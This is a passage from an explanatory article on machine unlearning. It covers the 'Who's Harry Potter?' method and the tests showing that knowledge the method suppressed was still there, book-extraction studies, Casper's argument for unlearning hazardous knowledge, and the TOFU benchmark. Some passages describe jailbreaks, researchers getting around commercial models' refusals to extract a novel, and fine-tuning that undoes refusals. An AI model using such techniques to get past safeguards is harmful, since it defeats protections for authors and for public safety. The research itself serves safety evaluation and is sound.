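# Ronen Eldan's "Who's Harry Potter?" and the shift in unlearning from copyrighted books to hazardous knowledge

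## What was "Who's Harry Potter?" meant to do, and how does its method work?

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft altered Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta had trained and released publicly, so that it mostly stopped producing material from J.K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels. They did this without retraining the model from scratch. This is called machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training data or no longer has a certain capability. The paper presented unlearning mainly as an answer to copyright problems. Within months, safety researchers were testing whether it could also remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks.

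### Why deleting the data does not change the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the token with the highest logit is the most probable. To produce text, the model picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation.

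The logits depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (about seven billion of them in Llama-2-7B) that start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and compares each prediction with the actual next token. If the model gave that token probability p, the loss is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a smaller, more carefully chosen text, starting from pretrained weights.

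No file inside the model holds a given book. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) explains, for personal data, that deleting text from the training data leaves the weights unchanged, and the weights may still be enough to recreate it. Researchers had already recovered accurate addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *Machine Unlearning*, by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), explains why a data point's influence is hard to isolate. Training is incremental, so once a data point has changed the weights, every later change builds on the altered weights, and nobody has an efficient way to measure how much that point contributed to the final model.

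Privacy law made unlearning a practical problem. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, but it was not clear what that right meant for a model already trained on the data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang with introducing the concept of unlearning in 2015. In *Making AI Forget You* (2019), Ginart, Guan and colleagues observed that for many standard models, the only way to remove data's influence completely is to retrain on the remaining data.

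Bourtoule's group tried to reduce the retraining needed to delete data. Their scheme splits the training data into shards in advance and trains a separate model on each, so the developer has to retrain only one of them after a deletion request. This was 4.63 and 2.45 times faster than full retraining on two simple datasets, but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task. Under the group's strict standard for success, unlearning a data point must yield the same distribution of models as never training on it.

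A scheme that must begin before training can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Approximate unlearning can be applied to such a model. It tries to imitate the result of retraining without the unwanted data, but doesn't guarantee a match. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes relaxing the requirement for an exact match in the hope of making the computation manageable. Large language models add another reason to accept this trade-off. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* points out that even a developer willing to pay for retraining would first have to find every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens.

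### A copyright problem first

Ronen Eldan is a mathematician known for his work in high-dimensional probability, according to the Blavatnik Awards' profile *Ronen Eldan*. In 2023, while at Microsoft Research, he co-wrote TinyStories, a paper on very small language models. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) lists him at OpenAI. Mark Russinovich came to "Who's Harry Potter?" from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business.

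The paper's abstract opens with the problem that language models train on internet text that often contains copyrighted work, which creates legal and ethical trouble for developers, users, authors and publishers. The introduction adds that several companies already faced lawsuits or pressure from regulators. Microsoft's companion blog post, *Who's Harry Potter? Making LLMs forget* (4 October 2023), also begins with copyright. Both texts then add private, false and toxic content as concerns. Neither lists weapons, and the paper's experiments and claims don't concern them.

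In the post, Eldan and Russinovich note that, according to several sources, Llama's training data included books3, a collection that contains the Harry Potter series and many other copyrighted works, including novels by one of the two authors. The comedian Sarah Silverman, the novelist Richard Kadrey and other writers sued Meta over Llama 1 and Llama 2, and Meta later acknowledged in that lawsuit that it had used books3, as Maruccia reported in *Meta admits using pirated books to train AI*. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta had tried to license books from publishers, found it harder than expected, and downloaded them from "shadow libraries" instead.

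Meta nevertheless won on the main point in June 2025, when the court granted it partial summary judgment on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025) quotes the court's reasoning that the use was "highly transformative", so the thirteen authors needed to win decisively on the fourth factor, harm to the market for their works. Although the ruling covers only one set of plaintiffs, the legal pressure to remove books from trained models looked weaker after it than in October 2023.

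Russinovich told Bloomberg, in remarks that MediaPost repeated, that Harry Potter was chosen from the collection because nearly anyone could think up a prompt to check whether the model still knew the story. The trade press largely kept the copyright framing. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to Harry Potter to make AI forget about copyright material* introduced the method as a possible answer to the debate over training on copyrighted works.

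### Why running the training backwards fails

Training on a text lowers the loss on that text. An obvious way to unlearn it is to run the same procedure in reverse and push the loss up. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, did exactly this. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x_T, the usual loss is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}),

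and they adjusted the weights to make L larger.

The method worked for Jang and colleagues' purpose, which was to protect short passages that an attacker might extract, such as personal details. They tested it on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with passages of 200 tokens each. When the largest model unlearned 32 passages at once, a score for how easily runs of ten tokens could be extracted fell from 70.4% to 1.6%, while average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%. Unlearning 128 passages at once made the models substantially worse at everything else, but unlearning them in four successive groups of 32 avoided almost all of that damage.

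Thirty-two such passages total 6,400 tokens. The forget set is the text that the model should unlearn, which the paper calls the "unlearn target". For Harry Potter, it contains about 3.1 million tokens, with 2.1 million from the books and another million from synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries about them. Eldan and Russinovich report that the reversed loss gave poor results in their setting, and they use two examples to explain why.

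In the first example, Harry Potter walks up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is". The next token in the text is "Harry", and a reversed loss penalises the model for predicting it. But a reader who had never heard of the books would also predict "Harry", because the name appears at the start of the sentence. So the penalty damages the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is". Most tokens in a novel can likewise be predicted from a knowledge of English, without knowing the plot.

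The second example is the sentence "Harry Potter's two best friends are". This prediction does depend on the books, and the baseline model (the model before unlearning) puts nearly all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione". Reversed training on "Ron" starts slowly because the gradient of −log p with respect to a token's own logit is p − 1, which has a size of only 0.01 if "Ron" has a probability of 0.99. If enough steps do bring "Ron" down, the most likely token becomes "Hermione", so the model is still completing the sentence with what it learned from the books.

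A penalty discourages certain outputs without specifying what the model should produce instead. Eldan and Russinovich therefore look for a generic prediction to replace each token, meaning the next token that a model never trained on the forget set would plausibly predict. Once they have these generic predictions, they can unlearn the text by ordinary fine-tuning towards them. However, no such model exists to supply the predictions, and if one did, it could simply be used in place of the original model.

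### The reinforced model

The first way of estimating generic predictions starts with the one easy operation, teaching the model more about Harry Potter. "Who's Harry Potter?" fine-tunes a copy of the baseline model on the forget set for three passes through the text. The resulting reinforced model tends to produce details from the books even when the prompt barely suggests them. Given "His best friends were", with no mention of Harry, it continues with Ron and Hermione.

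The reinforced model is useless as a product but valuable for comparison. Tokens whose logits rose during the extra training probably belong to the books, and tokens whose logits stayed put or fell probably do not. Eldan and Russinovich turn this into a formula:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the formula lowers only the logits that went up. The constant α sets the size of the penalty, and "Who's Harry Potter?" uses α = 5. The token with the highest score becomes the generic prediction.

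A small example shows the arithmetic. All the logits here are invented. Suppose three tokens compete for the next place in a sentence:

| Token | Baseline logit | Reinforced logit | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 12 | 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 |
| Hermione | 9 | 10.5 | 9 − 5 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| her | 6 | 6 | 6 − 5 × 0 = 6 |

The baseline model would have continued with "Ron". The formula lowers both names enough that "her" becomes the most likely next word. Because it penalises both names at once, it avoids the reversed loss's problem of one name replacing another.

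The formula can also strengthen an association it was supposed to weaken. In one of the paper's sentences, Harry leaves Dumbledore's office and sets off to find a friend. The baseline model might favour "Ron", while the reinforced model, which knows the plot in more detail, might favour "Hermione". Suppose the invented baseline logits stay the same and the reinforced ones are 9.8 for "Ron", 11 for "Hermione" and 6 for "her". "Hermione" then falls to 9 − 5 × 2 = −1. The logit for "Ron" went down slightly in reinforcement, so ReLU gives zero and "Ron" stays at 10. Because "Hermione" has fallen, the probability of "Ron" among the three tokens rises from about 72% to about 98%.

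The comparison can also miss text specific to the book when a prompt already contains a main character's name. The baseline model's probabilities for the book's own continuation are then often so high that further training barely changes them, which leaves almost no difference to detect.

### Anchor terms and generic labels

The second way to estimate generic predictions is to replace expressions peculiar to the books with neutral ones. The authors gave random passages from the forget set to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and asked it to list these expressions with a substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball", "Ron" became "Tom" and "Harry" became "Jon". The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries. The paper calls the original expressions anchor terms and the substitutes generic translations.

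Next, the method replaces the anchor terms throughout a passage with their translations and runs the baseline model on the altered text. When the text says that "Jon" studies something, the model should be unlikely to continue with "magic". Its predictions should be much closer to those of a model that was never trained on the series.

The full procedure combines the two ideas. It cuts the forget set into blocks of 512 tokens. For each block, the baseline logits in the formula come from the translated text, and the reinforced logits come from the original. In the earlier sentence where "Ron" survived, the baseline model might (again with invented numbers) give "Ron" 3, "Hermione" 2 and "her" 6 on the translated text, while the reinforced logits are still 9.8, 11 and 6. Translation has removed the high starting score that protected "Ron" before, so "Ron" now scores 3 − 5 × 6.8 = −31. "Hermione"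 scores 2 − 5 × 9 = −43, and "her" stays at 6, the highest of the three.

Translation also creates a problem. Suppose that in the original text Harry goes up to someone and says, "Hi, my name is Harry". In the translated version, Jon introduces himself as Jon, so the label for the last word is "Jon". But the fine-tuning input is the original text, so training on this pair would teach the model that people called Harry introduce themselves as Jon. "Who's Harry Potter?" reports that such training did produce inconsistent text. To fix this, the method excludes an anchor term's later appearances in a block from the loss, and lowers the logits of translations for anchor terms that have already appeared. It also has to track which positions in the two texts correspond, because a term and its translation, such as "Hogwarts" and "Mystic Academy", may have different numbers of tokens.

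The last step is to fine-tune the baseline model with the original text as input and the generic predictions as labels. In the paper's sample of this training data, the label is "her" for "Ron", "Jack" for one "Harry", and "gaze" for the "wands" that characters direct into every corner. About 150 gradient steps are enough.

Eldan and Russinovich describe their aim as breaking the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", so the model has to see the original names in the input and learn to continue the text differently. If it only learned to treat "Harry" as "Jon" everywhere, a user could type "Jon", translate the names in the answer back, and recover the whole story.

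The procedure uses no retain set (a separate collection of text or facts that the model must keep). Instead, the training labels protect the model's other knowledge, because most of them are sensible English. "Who's Harry Potter?" expects the model to lose some related material too, such as encyclopedia articles about the series, and proposes fine-tuning on that material afterwards to restore it.

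### What the authors measured

Unlearning took far less computing time than retraining would. Pretraining Llama-2-7B took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The unlearning took about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning according to the abstract, or two according to the body of the paper, which reports half an hour on four processors.

"Who's Harry Potter?" measures forgetting with a score called Familiarity, which rates how much Harry Potter knowledge a model's output reveals. One version uses 300 prompts, each drawn from a passage in the books. GPT-4 sorted the model's completions into four classes, two of which counted toward the score. Completions that revealed names or details unique to the books had a weight of five, and those that brought in wizards or fantasy without any such hint in the prompt had a weight of one. GPT-4's sorting was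 inaccurate, so the final model's completions were also checked by hand. A second version uses 30 prompts and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to next tokens specific to the books.

| Measure | Before unlearning | After 20 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 |
| ARC-challenge (science questions) | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.414 |
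| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.557 |

Most of the drop in Familiarity comes within the first 20 steps. The next hundred steps reduce it much less and lower accuracy on ARC-challenge by about twice as much as the first 20 did. The total loss on ARC-challenge is still only 2.6 percentage points, the largest among the paper's seven benchmarks. Individual predictions changed more. After the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero, and the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%.

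These numbers are good, but they come from Eldan and Russinovich's own prompts. The two conceded that a more adversarial test might recover more Harry Potter knowledge, and they released the unlearned Llama chat model (the WHP model) so that others could try. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) soon reported that removing Harry Potter was harder than the paper had suggested.

"Who's Harry Potter?" also tests the method on a version of phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model ordinarily trained only on synthetic data, with the forget set mixed into that data. It describes the results as very similar but prints only the Llama figures. Comparing the unlearned model with the ordinary phi-1.5 would have tested the central claim directly, because the ordinary version is a rough stand-in for a model never trained on the books.

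Eldan and Russinovich tested whether the method needs both its parts. With the reinforced model alone, the completion score never dropped "by more than a factor of 0.3" under any settings, and the method failed completely on prompts as basic as the one about Harry's best friends. The anchor terms alone (α = 0 in the formula) did much better. They could match the full method's Familiarity score, but they lowered general benchmark scores more: ARC-challenge fell to 0.40, HellaSwag to 0.54, and WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0.61, compared with 0.657 for the full method. The dictionary of anchor terms evidently causes most of the forgetting, and the reinforced model mainly limits the damage to everything else. Because the method depends so heavily on a list of peculiar names, it is well suited to a fantasy series, but Eldan and Russinovich doubted that it would carry over easily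 to textbooks.

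## Did the model forget Harry Potter, and what limits had the authors stated?

In the abstract of "Who's Harry Potter?", Eldan and Russinovich claim that about an hour of fine-tuning can "effectively erase the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter-related content". They are much more careful in the conclusion, where they acknowledge that more adversarial tests might extract knowledge theirs missed and that token probabilities might reveal knowledge that the model's answers don't. They compared checking for unlearning to jailbreaking, which means searching for prompts that get a model past its safety training. They wanted outsiders to test the WHP model because even many failed attempts don't rule out a prompt that works.

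Outsiders recovered some of the erased knowledge. The WHP model had mostly stopped writing Harry Potter stories, but it could still answer questions about them. This supports the caution in the paper's conclusion more than the claim in its abstract.

### Leaks under ordinary prompts

Eldan and Russinovich had found a few leaks themselves. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed a "Hogwarts School for Magic" from a "Harry Hex" series. It also still gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding insult for people with non-magical parents. They argued that this was Wikipedia-level knowledge that didn't require reading the books. They guessed that the leaks came from training text about merchandise, theme parks and other subjects outside the forget set, but they couldn't check because they had no access to Llama's training data.

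Adam Shostack, a writer on computer security, found more leaks of this kind in March 2024. In *The Boy Who Survived*, he describes running the model on a 2019 iMac and getting two explicit mentions of Harry Potter in ten prompts, both with the wrong author. The model correctly explained that a "muggle" is a non-magical person in the Harry Potter books, but credited the books to Terry Pratchett. Two other answers resembled the books, one with a "harry harris" series and one with a villain called "Voldemar Grunther". In a separate, later test, Shostack's prompt mentioned a man named Harry Potter, and the model correctly named J.K. Rowling and "The Boy Who Lived".

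Ten prompts are too few to estimate how often the model leaks, and Shostack didn't run them on the original model for comparison. But a few counterexamples are enough to show that "erase" was too strong a word. He also asked the muggle question twice in almost the same words, and only one answer named Harry Potter, so a test that samples one answer per prompt can easily miss a leak.

### Evidence in the token probabilities

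The warning about token probabilities proved right within weeks. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, October 2023) introduced a way to tell whether a model was trained on a given text. A text that wasn't in the training data usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities, while a text that was contains fewer. The method averages the log probabilities of the 20% of tokens that the model rates least likely. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data.

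Shi and colleagues cut the first four Harry Potter books into about 1,000 passages of 512 words and scored each passage with both the WHP model and the original model. For 188 passages, the two scores were within about 15% of each other, which suggested that unlearning might have failed there. Perplexity, a standard measure that uses every token in the passage, flagged none of them.

The group then gave the WHP model the first 200 words of each flagged passage and sampled 20 continuations. GPT-4 rated their similarity to the real story on a scale from 1 to 5, and ten of the 188 passages (5.3%) scored at least 4. This is modest evidence, because 200 words of Rowling's text reveal a lot about what happens next, and the experiment had no comparison with a model that had never been trained on the books.

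The 1,000 questions GPT-4 wrote were more revealing. The same screening picked out 103 on which unlearning might have failed. On average, the model's answers to these contained 23% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 10% for the other questions. Some correct answers prove little because the model could have guessed them, such as that a dragon guards treasure. But it also named Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog, and correctly said that "Alohomora" unlocks doors, though it attributed the spell to a "Magic for Good" series by John G. Hartness. As with Shostack's muggle example, the model retained the fact without its link to Rowling.

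### What Familiarity could not detect

Lynch, Guo and colleagues published the broadest test in February 2024, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They thank Eldan for correspondence and evaluation prompts. On Familiarity, Eldan and Russinovich's own measure, the WHP model scored 77% lower than the original. The original paper reported a larger drop, but the values aren't comparable because Lynch and colleagues used a later version of GPT-4 as the grader and a different scale, with weights of 1 and 0.2 instead of 5 and 1.

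Much of the unlearning held up on this measure. The WHP model still scored lower than the original when GPT-4 translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, but Llama-2 did so badly in those languages that the result is weak evidence. Telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter also lowered its Familiarity, but less than the fine-tuning did.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives a less favourable result for Russian. When a model was asked in Russian who Harry Potter was after Harry Potter unlearning, its answer identified him as a character from Rowling's novels. Both results can be right, because this was a direct question about a famous name, whereas Lynch's group used translated story-continuation prompts.

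Other tests raised the WHP model's Familiarity. Two jailbreak prompts had a modest effect, as did adding a summary of the series or the opening lines of the first book to the prompt. Further training had a larger effect. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both the WHP model and the original on excerpts from the first three books. After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, the WHP model's Familiarity was close to the original's before fine-tuning. The return of unlearned knowledge after a little further training is called relearning. Some of the gain may have been new learning, because the excerpts contain Harry Potter names. Fine-tuning a model never trained on the books would have shown how much.

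Lynch and colleagues suspected that Familiarity favours this method. To score highly, a model has to produce Harry Potter terms that weren't in the prompt, and the method trains the model to avoid those terms when it continues a passage. A low score may therefore show only that the model has stopped using the vocabulary.

They therefore had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions. In one version, the models answered by choosing "A" or "B", so they didn't need to produce any Harry Potter terms. The gap between the original model and the WHP model shrank greatly. In another version, the models wrote short answers, and the WHP model did slightly better than the original. Unlearning is unlikely to have improved its knowledge of the books, so it probably lost little of what these questions tested.

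The knowledge could also be detected in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to test whether they encode an answer. On easy questions, probes found the right answer in the WHP model as accurately as in the original. On hard questions, where the wrong answer was also plausible and related to Harry Potter, they were somewhat less accurate on the WHP model. The hard questions are the better test, because someone who didn't know the books could sometimes rule out the wrong answer to an easy one.

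These results suggest that the WHP model's training suppressed its knowledge of Harry Potter without removing it from the weights, so the knowledge could still be recovered. The training had changed how the model continued a story much more than what it could work out about one.

Harry Potter was even harder to remove from larger models. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, repeated the method on four models, then ran an automated search for additions to each prompt that would draw out remaining knowledge. With the search, the share of prompts that produced a Harry Potter reference rose from zero to 8.4% for Llama-2-7B, from 15.5% to 53.4% for Llama-2-13B, and from 22.7% to 67.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. To and Le give no figures for the same search on the original models, so part of each increase may come from the search itself, though the newer and larger models already produced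 references without it.

### Related knowledge, distinctive names and non-fiction

As expected, the model lost related knowledge. Lynch and colleagues tested five neighbouring subjects with about 50 prompts each and found lower Familiarity in four. The losses were significant for the making of the Harry Potter films and for English mythology. The original paper's general benchmarks missed these losses because none covered such subjects.

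Eldan and Russinovich proposed restoring such knowledge by further fine-tuning, but this may be difficult. If a summary of the series in the prompt can bring back some of the unlearned material, training on encyclopedia articles about the series might too.

The books' unusual names made the task easier, and so did GPT-4's knowledge of the novels. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that GPT-4 already had this knowledge when it listed the anchor terms, but their preliminary experiments suggested that a model without it could still pick out the terms. They also proposed counting unusual phrases as an alternative, and left a proper study for later.

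Their doubt about textbooks also concerned ideas, which make up much of a textbook's content and can be put in many different words. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) extends the method from fictional characters to facts about real people. To unlearn facts about Wilhelm Wattenbach, it replaces his name with that of a lesser-known person, such as "Paul Marston", and asks the original model where that person was born. The model's answer then becomes the training target for the sentence about Wattenbach. This version still needs a name to replace, and a chemical principle or a method of proof has no equivalent, so the doubt about abstract ideas remains.

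### Copying is a narrower problem than knowing

Most of these tests measured the wrong thing for copyright, which protects an author's wording but doesn't stop anyone from knowing the plot. A model can say who Aragog is without copying Rowling's text. Shi's group rated how closely a continuation followed the story, and Lynch's eight tests measured familiarity and factual knowledge. Neither group measured how much of the books the WHP model could reproduce word for word.

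*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that separates these questions. One score compares a model's continuation of a passage with the exact text, a second checks its answers to factual questions, and a third tests for statistical signs that it was trained on the text. The forget set is the Harry Potter books, and the retain set is a fan-written wiki about them, so a model should forget the novels but keep general knowledge of their world.

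Lee and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods on models with seven billion parameters. Most reduced both copying and factual recall to some degree, but the models often also lost material they were supposed to keep. Only one method avoided leaving severe traces of the original training. A model can fail this third test by unlearning too much as well as too little, because an unnaturally low probability for a text also reveals that someone tried to remove it. The books remain a difficult case. *GROM* (2026), which introduces a much faster unlearning method, notes that the text to forget and the text to keep are hard to separate because both concern the same fictional universe.

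By 2025 Russinovich himself was working on the narrower goal of stopping a model from reproducing a text verbatim while leaving it able to answer questions about Harry Potter. In *Obliviate*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) argue that this is easier than unlearning and closer to what AI companies and copyright owners were negotiating over.

Their method changes the model's predictions at regular intervals in the protected text, which in the main experiments means every sixth token. At each of these positions, it takes the model's ten most likely tokens, deletes the top one and rescales the rest. For example, with invented numbers and only three candidates, if the model gives "pointing" 80%, "staring" 12% and "looking" 8%, the new targets are 60% for "staring" and 40% for "looking". Fine-tuning moves the model towards these targets, while a second part of the loss keeps its predictions at the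 other positions close to the originals. Once the model picks a different word, its continuation soon diverges from the original text.

This shows why preventing copying is the easier task. Changing a word every so often is enough to break up a long quotation. But to make a model forget a subject, the developer has to change its answers to every question about that subject, however someone phrases it.

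Russinovich and Salem tested four models with six to eight billion parameters. They first trained the models to recite ten artificial articles of about 380 words each. After unlearning, the longest sequence of words that the models' output shared with an article fell from more than 360 words to four or five. For passages from ten well-known books, including the first Harry Potter novel, it fell to between two and five words. They describe the loss on general benchmarks as below 1%. This is true of most of their results, but Qwen-2.5-7B lost about two percentage points on the commonsense test WinoGrande.

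*Obliviate* states that its method was designed for ordinary use and that a determined attacker could still extract information about the text. It also notes that the method makes it harder to prove a company trained on a particular book, since that proof often depends on getting the model to recite it. The method might therefore reduce copying of a publisher's books but also leave the publisher with less evidence for a lawsuit.

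### How much newer models can recite

Meanwhile, the amount of text at stake had grown. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, repeating this every ten characters through the book. Even if a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it has only about a 0.5% chance of producing all 50, so a 50% probability for the whole sequence is very high.

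The results for the first Harry Potter novel varied enormously between three models that had all trained on books3:

| Model | Share of the book reproducible with probability of at least 1% | Share with probability of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Cooper and colleagues could make Llama 3.1 70B generate a nearly perfect copy of the entire novel from its first few words. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives the novel's length as 304 pages. Yet most models had memorised little of most books. Every model had memorised less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. Harry Potter is therefore an unusually hard test of whether a developer can prevent copying, and a poor guide to how much of an ordinary novel a model contains.

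Commercial models could also recite the book, despite their safeguards. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening of the first novel and asked them to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the book and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused until the researchers got around their safeguards. Anthropic's model then produced almost the whole book, while OpenAI's stopped after the first chapter. Most of the experiments with copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text.

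When a model refuses to quote a book, the text remains in its weights, and fine-tuning can make the model reproduce it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books, then prompting them with plot summaries of the author's other books. Models that had refused direct requests for long excerpts then reproduced text verbatim.

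Whether that matters legally depends on what counts as a copy. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised a book may be an infringing copy, even if nobody can practically extract the text. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court accepted a similar argument in a case against OpenAI, which was under appeal when they wrote. The two American rulings they discuss depended on other questions, and both judges noted that the plaintiffs hadn't shown substantial copying in the models' output. If the German view prevails, developers will need to remove a book's text from the model's weights, not just stop the model from reciting it.

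## How did unlearning research move from books to hazardous knowledge?

A court may have to decide whether a hidden copy of a novel in a model's weights breaks the law, but hidden knowledge of how to carry out an attack is dangerous regardless of any ruling, because anyone who gets past the model's safety training can use it. In December 2023, two months after "Who's Harry Potter?", Stephen Casper (2023) used this point to argue for unlearning as a safety measure in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*. Casper also co-authored Lynch's paper testing the WHP model.

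### Casper's case for forgetting

Developers usually fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests. Casper pointed out that jailbreaks get around these refusals and that further fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can undo them. He argued that both failures occur because fine-tuning rewards or penalises a model's outward behaviour, and so tends not to remove what the model learned in pretraining. He compared fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around abilities the model already had.

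His remedy, which he called scoping, was to limit models in high-stakes settings to the knowledge their job requires. A model without a dangerous ability can't reveal it, even through a failure that nobody thought to test for. Unlearning and curating the training data were two ways to do this. He expected Eldan and Russinovich's method to be useful but limited, because it also works by fine-tuning, and he cited Shi and colleagues' evidence that it had left knowledge in the model.

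The post's running example was bioterrorism. A properly scoped model should pass a high-school Advanced Placement biology exam but fail an exam on making new pathogens. It should fail the pathogen exam even if the exam is in a language with little training text, the examiner uses a jailbreak or supplies relevant papers, or someone has fine-tuned the model on a little related biology. This is a much stricter standard than Familiarity, and Casper knew of very little work applying such methods to leading models.

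Two exchanges in the comments anticipated the research that followed. One reader suggested fictional worlds such as Harry Potter as practice targets because they are harmless and fairly separate from other knowledge. The reply was that this separateness might be a flaw, because a useful test must check whether a method can remove knowledge of biotechnology without removing mathematics and physics. Another reader objected that academic unlearning mostly tried to cancel the influence of individual data points. If a few documents hold the dangerous knowledge, a developer can leave them out of training. The harder case is a model that learns to carry out cyberattacks from computer science textbooks that are each harmless on their own.

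### TOFU and the invented authors

The next major benchmark, *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), was still designed for the older goal of privacy. Maini, Feng and colleagues introduced it in January 2024 and questioned whether Harry Potter was a sensible thing to unlearn. Superheroes, pop stars and former presidents appear in so many documents that it is unclear what forgetting them would mean. The group expected privacy requests to concern people who appear only rarely, such as someone mentioned in a single Wikipedia article.

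They therefore used GPT-4 to create 200 fictional authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. In an early trial with 50 authors, most were born between 1970 and 1980, and their book titles often contained "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". To get more variety, the group fixed details such as birthplace, birth year and genre in advance and took title words from a list of real books.

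Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) while keeping the others. Because the facts come from a single known file, the group could also fine-tune a fresh copy of each model on the retain set alone. This retain model never saw the forget set, so it provides a comparison that nobody had for Llama and Harry Potter.

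The benchmark's main score, forget quality, measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retain model. It starts with a truth ratio for each question in the forget set:

R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/n) ÷ P(right answer)^(1/n)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to an answer given the question, and n is the number of tokens in that answer, included so that long answers aren't penalised for their length. The average covers five wrong answers. The right answer is a paraphrase, so a model can't pass by losing only the exact wording it memorised.

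One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that a model gives the right answer to a question about her a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong answers an average of 0.15. Its truth ratio is 0.15/0.6, or 0.25. A model never trained on text about her would probably give the right and wrong answers more similar probabilities, so its ratio should be closer to 1.

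The two models each produce a set of ratios, which the benchmark compares with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between the two distributions:

D = max |F_unlearned(x) − F_retain(x)|

F(x) is the share of questions with a truth ratio of x or less. The forget quality is the test's p-value for D, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. If it is below the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference between the models is statistically significant. Llama's p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ before unlearning 10% of the authors.

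A high p-value means only that the test found no difference. The smallest forget set has 40 questions, so the test could easily miss a real difference there.

Model utility, the other main score, combines nine numbers. The benchmark calculates three measures (the probability of the right answer, word overlap with it, and a version of the truth ratio) for each of three groups: the retained authors, real authors and general facts. It then takes the harmonic mean of the nine results, which drops sharply if even one is very low. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

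Maini and colleagues tested four simple methods, though not Eldan and Russinovich's. One was the reversed loss that Jang's group had used. Two others combined this loss with a retain set, either by training normally on the retain set or by keeping the model's predictions on it close to the original ones. The last trained the model to reply that it didn't know.

All four did poorly. With 1% of the authors to unlearn, utility held up, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 on Llama, and no method got past 0.05 even with twice as much training. A difference should have been hardest to detect on this forget set. With larger forget sets, some models reached high forget quality, but only after they had become useless. One answered a question about an author's plans with a broken sentence that ended in "running running running".

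Unlearning did the most damage to the knowledge most similar to what was being removed. When Llama unlearned ten invented authors with one of the methods that used a retain set, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors declined less, and those about general facts barely changed.

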